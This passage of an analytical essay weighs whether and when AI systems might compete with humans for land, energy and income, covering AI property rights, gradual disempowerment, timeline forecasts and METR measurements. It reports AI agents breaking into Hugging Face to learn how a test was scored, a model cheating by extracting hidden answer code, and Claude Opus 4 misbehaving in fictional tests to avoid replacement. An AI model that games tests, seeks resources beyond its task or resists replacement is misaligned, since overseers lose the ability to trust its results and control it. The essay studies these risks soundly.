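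Gans's main argument is that an AI might not want to become powerful. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs that specialise in particular tasks, and that gaining power requires a specialist in power. An AI that wanted paperclips would then have the same problem with that specialist as humans have with the paperclip maker. The specialist would have different goals and more strength, so it could take the paperclip maker's resources too, leaving it with no paperclips. The paperclip maker therefore leaves the specialist switched off. It can still switch on research AIs, because they have no power to take anything from it. Anything it gets from others must then come from voluntary trade.

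Gans lists the ways this could fail. An AI might be better than we are at giving another AI exactly the goals it wants. It might also be able to improve itself without creating a separate AI, while keeping its original goals. In that case, the danger returns in full. He presents his result as conditions that would give some assurance if true, not as a reason for complacency.

These conditions look hard to meet. An AI that can copy itself already has a helper that may share its goals, and companies are trying to make AIs more capable whether or not the AIs would choose it. Gans also infers that humans cannot be worse off if AIs obtain resources only through voluntary trade. That is true of the people who trade, but a tenant can lose a home when the landlord willingly sells the property for a data centre.

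### Giving AIs property and contract rights

So far, only the machine has chosen between peace and conflict, but humans could also attack first. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that under today's law both sides are likely to be trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. The payoffs might look like this, with the humans' first:

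| | Machines keep the peace | Machines attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the machines don't attack, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the machines attack, humans get 1 by attacking too and 0 if they don't. The machines face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

A promise not to attack doesn't solve the problem, because each side would gain by breaking it. *Beyond Control*, a summary of the article, explains that a slight change in the balance of power could end a peace based only on promises.

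Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, propose to make peace more profitable by giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them. They compare these rights to those that corporations and countries already have. An AI that owned nothing and could not enforce a bargain would have little reason to work for us. With these rights, it could make a long series of small deals that benefit both sides, and a war would prevent any later deals.

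If trade raises each side's payoff from peace from 3 to 6 in the example, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner, since attacking yields only 5. But attacking is still the better choice against someone who is about to attack. Rights can therefore make a stable peace possible, but they don't guarantee it, because each side still has to trust that the other wants peace.

One objection is that the gains from trade may not last once machines can do human work. Another is that the rights have to be credible. An AI that expected the next parliament to confiscate its savings would be in the situation described in the third row of the earlier table, where trade may end at any time. Several American states have already passed laws against AI personhood.

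A more fundamental objection is that giving AIs property rights could make peaceful rivalry worse. Korinek found that humans could escape falling wages if machines had no property rights and humans collected all the rent on land. An AI that could own land could legally outbid us for it, and courts would protect its purchases. Gans thinks his result may be consistent with proposals to bar AIs from owning property. A compromise might let AIs own money and compute but not land, which would leave them something to lose. Lawmakers would then have to stop AIs from buying land through companies.

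The proposal also makes sense only for AIs with goals of their own. If an AI does what its owner wants, the owner would in effect control any property held in its name, possibly with less liability.

### Losing control of resources without a conflict

Humans could lose their resources even if no machine attacked anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve us reasonably well partly because they need us. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and about 60 percent of output goes to workers. If machines replaced people in these roles, institutions could keep growing without providing for people.

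This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose two companies compete, and one lets AI make its decisions while the other has a person check each AI decision. If checking makes the second company slower and more expensive, it loses customers until it stops checking or closes. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer skilled humans and more reason to use AI. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less need to listen to its citizens, and those companies can use their profits to influence its laws.

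Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, humans remain rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute case, they can no longer afford basic necessities, because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Humans could grow richer through trade and still lose land they need. Suppose the economy grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while the share that humans control falls from 100 percent to 20 percent. Humans now have 200, twice as much as before. But if everyone spends the same proportion of their income on land, humans can afford only a fifth of it, less than the third that farming uses today. They could still eat well if farming became much more productive, but doubling their income would not by itself secure the land.

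One reply is that human owners would still direct the machines. An AI that faithfully served its owner would warn of the danger, and shareholders could tell companies to behave differently. Kulveit and colleagues answer that making each AI do what its designers want is not enough, because anyone who held back would still lose out to competitors. This is convincing for a single company but less so for a government, which can impose the same rule on every company.

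Another reply is that people who do no paid work can keep a large share of income through politics. Pensioners do so in most rich countries, and Norway remained a democracy after oil made its government less dependent on income tax. These examples show that institutions don't abandon people as soon as they stop being useful. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and many other oil states have never been democracies.

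People might also notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this because each institution that could resist would be under pressure from the others. They may underestimate how strongly voters would react to losing their incomes, especially if it happened quickly. A slow decline hidden by economic growth would be harder to resist. Because this route requires neither machines with desires nor illegal acts, it may be the most important one for a claim about the next hundred years.

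### What AI agents have done so far

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is directly relevant to these arguments. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, investigated and judged in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the test was scored.

The break-in fits Omohundro's argument quite well. Information about the scoring was useful for the agents' task, so they sought it, crossing a boundary that nobody had told them to cross. This is also evidence that a program's goals can lead it beyond the problem its designers set. It counts against the ownership argument too, because OpenAI owned and directed the agents but did not prevent the break-in.

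The break-in does not show that the agents wanted anything lasting. An interest in a test's scoring gives an agent no reason to accumulate land or money once the test is over. About 500 of the roughly 1,200 agents did not take part. Earlier training may also have rewarded the agents for paying attention to scoring, which would make this a habit rather than a long-term plan. Anthropic's tests in fictional scenarios, where Claude Opus 4 sometimes misbehaved to avoid replacement, come closer to testing self-preservation, but they may not predict behaviour in ordinary use.

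Researchers could get better evidence by varying the goal and the resources separately. For example, they could give agents a task that needs 10 units of compute and leave 1,000 within reach. An agent that takes 10 is using resources for its task, while one that takes all 1,000, does the same in unrelated tasks and keeps them after finishing would look much more like a mind with aims of its own. However, even an agent without lasting aims can compete with humans for resources.

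A clean record in tests would be only partly reassuring. As of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found no model spontaneously trying to replicate, but the weight of such a finding depends on how many runs the testers watched. If researchers watch 1,000 independent runs and never see an agent take resources without permission, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the true rate is still about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a company running a million agents a day would have about 3,000 cases daily. Conversely, one case in a million runs would make the news, but we would learn almost nothing from it about how the other agents behave.

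## Putting a date on the rivalry

Someone who asks when machines will compete with humans could mean any of four dates, which may be decades apart. Data centre operators can outbid a household for electricity before any machine can do an accountant's job, and machines could then do most jobs for decades without owning anything.

| What happens | What we would observe | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of machines bid against households | A regulator raises household bills to pay for power lines that data centres need | Possible in some regions, but with no consistent effect on prices |
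| Machines match humans at most work | Employers in most occupations would rather lose their staff than their AI | Not yet, even at AI companies |
| Machines press on energy and land | Data centres use a quarter of the world's electricity, and workers in many countries can afford less land and power | Data centres used 1.7 percent in 2025 |
| Machines hold resources in their own right | A court upholds a machine's title to property, or a machine controls a fortune that no human can withdraw | No known case |

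These events need not happen in that order. A company run by AI agents could put a fortune beyond its shareholders' reach while such agents were still rare. Governments might transfer resources to machines on purpose. In *AI #197*, an issue of his newsletter, Mowshowitz describes a debate about whether people should hand the future over to AI if they can make it trustworthy. He opposes handing it over, but thinks very strong forces would push people towards doing so.

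Pressure on energy doesn't depend on machines matching us either, because a server that makes videos can use as much electricity as one that does accounts. The IEA projects that data centres will use about 3 percent of the world's electricity in 2030. If their use then grew by 15 percent a year and total demand by 3 percent, they would reach a quarter of the total in about 2049. If their use grew by 8 percent a year instead, they would reach that share in about 2075.

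### Forecasts of when machines will match human work

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median forecast for when they will agree is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

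AI Impacts asks AI researchers about machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Metaculus, a forecasting website, collects predictions from the public. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, publishes its own dates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Forecast | What has to happen | Even chance by |
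|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a long conversation test and several exams, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, September 2026 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
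| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

These forecasters disagree less than they seem to, because their dates are for different things. Kokotajlo's date covers only programming. FRI's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, so ordinary office workers could face competition well before it arrives. But FRI's definition also allows AGI to cost up to five times as much as human labour, and at that price few employers would use it to replace anyone.

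Even one survey can produce dates 69 years apart. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked researchers when machines could be built to do any *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their answers gave an even chance by 2116, compared with 2047 for every *task*. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. People who disagree about whether competition is a century away could therefore both cite this survey.

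The forecasts also depend on what governments and companies do. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project said its dates assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible. That may not happen. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a voluntary slowdown, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

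Some prominent researchers expect slower progress. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has put AGI about a decade away, which is later than is typical in his industry but still much sooner than a century. The computer scientist Yann LeCun doubts that large language models can lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, current trends may stall, but he is objecting to one method, and researchers would have a hundred years to find another.

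### Why a median is not a deadline

FRI's experts give a 25 percent chance that agreement on AGI comes by 2039 and a 75 percent chance that it comes by 2065, again assuming it comes before 2100. Multiplying by 0.8 removes that assumption and gives chances of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, which moves the even-chance date from 2050 to about 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to different questions may come from different experts.

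These experts think it more likely than not that 2050 will pass without AGI, so that outcome would not refute them. But they also see a one in five chance of AGI by 2039, so their forecast does not make it safe to ignore AI until 2050.

*AI 2027* led to the same mistake. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. So Kokotajlo saw about an even chance that events would take longer. Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was 2030.

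The exact question also matters. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses an earlier FRI question in which experts predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best description of AI in 2030. FRI first reported these shares as the scenarios' probabilities. But if we knew that 23 percent of panelists would choose a scenario, the chance that most would choose it would be zero. FRI later corrected its wording.

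### What METR's time horizons measure

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate is 5 to 66 hours.

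Values above 16 hours were unreliable on METR's task set at the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, so one extra success would raise the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. METR (2026) had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

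Cheating made the problem worse. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer (METR, 2026).

In November, METR published new results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) had found the same rate and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it apparently hasn't yet.

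Models did much worse at tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. But they are improving here too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago.

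Critics doubt that the time horizon measures much of importance. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that the original tasks had automatic scoring, rarely penalized mistakes and never involved working with others. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objects to using human working time as the measure of difficulty. Copying a thousand addresses takes a person longer than spotting a flaw in a contract, but it isn't harder. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complains that people took METR's first study as proof that AGI was five years away, though it provided little evidence about AGI.

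Equal proportional increases in AI's time horizon aren't equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

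The strongest evidence against short timelines comes from work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from Google and OpenAI to find the length of real task at which AI succeeds 80 percent of the time. It was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, and Naam found that the gap is growing.

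His figures are a good reason to doubt forecasts for 2027, but they don't support a date a century away. Suppose a machine counted as an artificial mind only when it could complete year-long (2,000-hour) tasks with 80 percent success. The task length would have to double about 13 times from 16 minutes, which would take 13 years at one doubling a year. For it to take a century, each doubling would have to take nearly eight years. Progress could stop before then, but that would need a separate argument, for example that machines will never acquire good judgement.

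### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Most of the dates above would move closer if AI systems began to do much of the research that improves them. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, although METR would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI.

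Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's further caveats that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff also estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

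In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human help, less than a year away. Naam replies that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but a company can also spend more on staff and experiments.

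OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that such figures don't independently show that science is moving faster. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they give to agents, as OpenAI acknowledges in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By OpenAI's version of a general capability index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is far from double Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year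 since late 2024.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff. Kokotajlo's milestone requires a company to be willing to give up all its human programmers, so by this rough measure OpenAI's research teams are less than halfway to it. People may answer a hypothetical question differently from a real one.

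Two other measurements suggest that humans still have a large advantage in difficult work. METR estimated how much someone trying to speed up the training of a small language model could spend on AI agents before human researchers became better value. The estimates for six models ranged from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The best model scored 12 percent on *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark of high-value work such as chip design, law and finance.

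Acceleration matters less over a century than over the next five years. If machines would match human work in 40 years at the old pace, doubling the pace would move the date from 2066 to 2046. Halving it would delay the date to 2106, which is still less than a century away.

### Late robots and late uploads

Even if capable robots are a long way off, other forms of competition could start sooner. FRI's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so its panel could agree that AGI exists while robots still couldn't install a kitchen. Suppose machines can do office work in 2045 and plumbing in 2095. In the fifty years between, data centres could compete for electricity and land, and their owners could grow much richer. Plumbers would face competition too, because former office workers would retrain and bid down the price of plumbing.

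Hanson once estimated that uploads, or software copies of human brains, were about a century away, and copying a brain may well take that long. But companies are building artificial minds by training software on data, which doesn't require scanning a brain.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

It is too early to score the hundred-year forecasts that Brooks and others made in the 2010s, but such dates move easily. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that all occupations would be fully automated by 2164. A year later, the date was 2116. Their date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. No discovery in 2023 showed that the world would automate its work 48 years sooner, so the 2023 forecasts are probably better evidence of researchers' mood than of when these changes will happen.

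80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their estimates in recent years, but none seemed especially reliable. People who expect AI soon have also been wrong. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that Americans once gave an even chance that AI would be able to do nearly all economically relevant work by 2026. In Walsh's survey, which GovAI cites, the median expert gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2061, and the median non-expert by 2039.

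Short-term forecasts can be tested sooner, and recent ones have predicted progress that was both too slow and too fast. In spring 2026, FRI's median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time at 3.4-hour tasks. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra, who now works at METR, says her software engineering forecasts looked much too cautious a month after she made them. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred. Its authors estimate that the actual pace has been about 70 to 90 percent of the pace in their scenario.

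When forecasters misjudge the next nine months, it is hard to justify 95 percent confidence in any date. They could still be right about the next hundred years, since quick gains and setbacks may average out.

### Estimating the chance of rivalry by 2126

Rivalry counts as serious here if machines' use of resources leaves many people unable to afford something they need. For this to happen through the market, four conditions must hold by 2126. The first probability below, 80 percent, comes from FRI, and the others are only illustrative.

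| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Artificial minds exist | 80% |
| They cost less than human workers | 90% |
| There are enough of them to press on energy or land | 60% |
| Laws, taxes and ownership fail to protect people with little property | 50% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.216, or about 22 percent. Readers can substitute their own numbers. Barnett, who gives a 2 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within a century, would probably choose higher probabilities for some of the conditions.

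The multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that the conditions above it have already been met. People usually estimate each one separately, which can make the result much too low. Rapid progress, for example, would make minds arrive sooner, cost less and multiply faster, and would leave governments less time to respond. Suppose a fast future and a slow one are equally likely:

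| Condition | Fast future | Slow future | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial minds exist | 98% | 62% | 80% |
| They cost less than human workers | 98% | 82% | 90% |
| There are enough of them | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Protection fails | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| All four | 61% | 5% | 33% |

The averages are the same as before, but the chance that all four conditions hold rises from 22 to 33 percent. It could never exceed 50 percent, the probability of the least likely condition.

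Meeting one condition could also make another less likely. If billions of cheap machines alarmed voters, governments might protect people more firmly. If the chance that protection fails then fell to 25 percent, the overall chance would be about 11 percent.

The calculation so far includes only the market route to rivalry, which has a 27 percent chance (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5) once artificial minds exist. Suppose there is also a 9 percent chance that machines cause the same harm by gathering resources for themselves, and that the two routes are otherwise independent. The chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.73 × 0.91, or about 34 percent. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that artificial minds exist gives 27 percent overall. If there is another 5 percent chance that ordinary data centres cause the harm without any artificial minds, the total rises to about 31 percent.

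Anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing one route into many conditions and leaving out the other routes.

Someone who is 95 percent sure that there will be no serious rivalry before 2126 must put the total probability below 5 percent. Even for the market route alone, they would have to put the chance that artificial minds exist by then below 19 percent if the other three numbers stayed the same. Someone who accepts the 80 percent estimate for that chance would need to show that the other three conditions have less than about a 6 percent chance of all being met.
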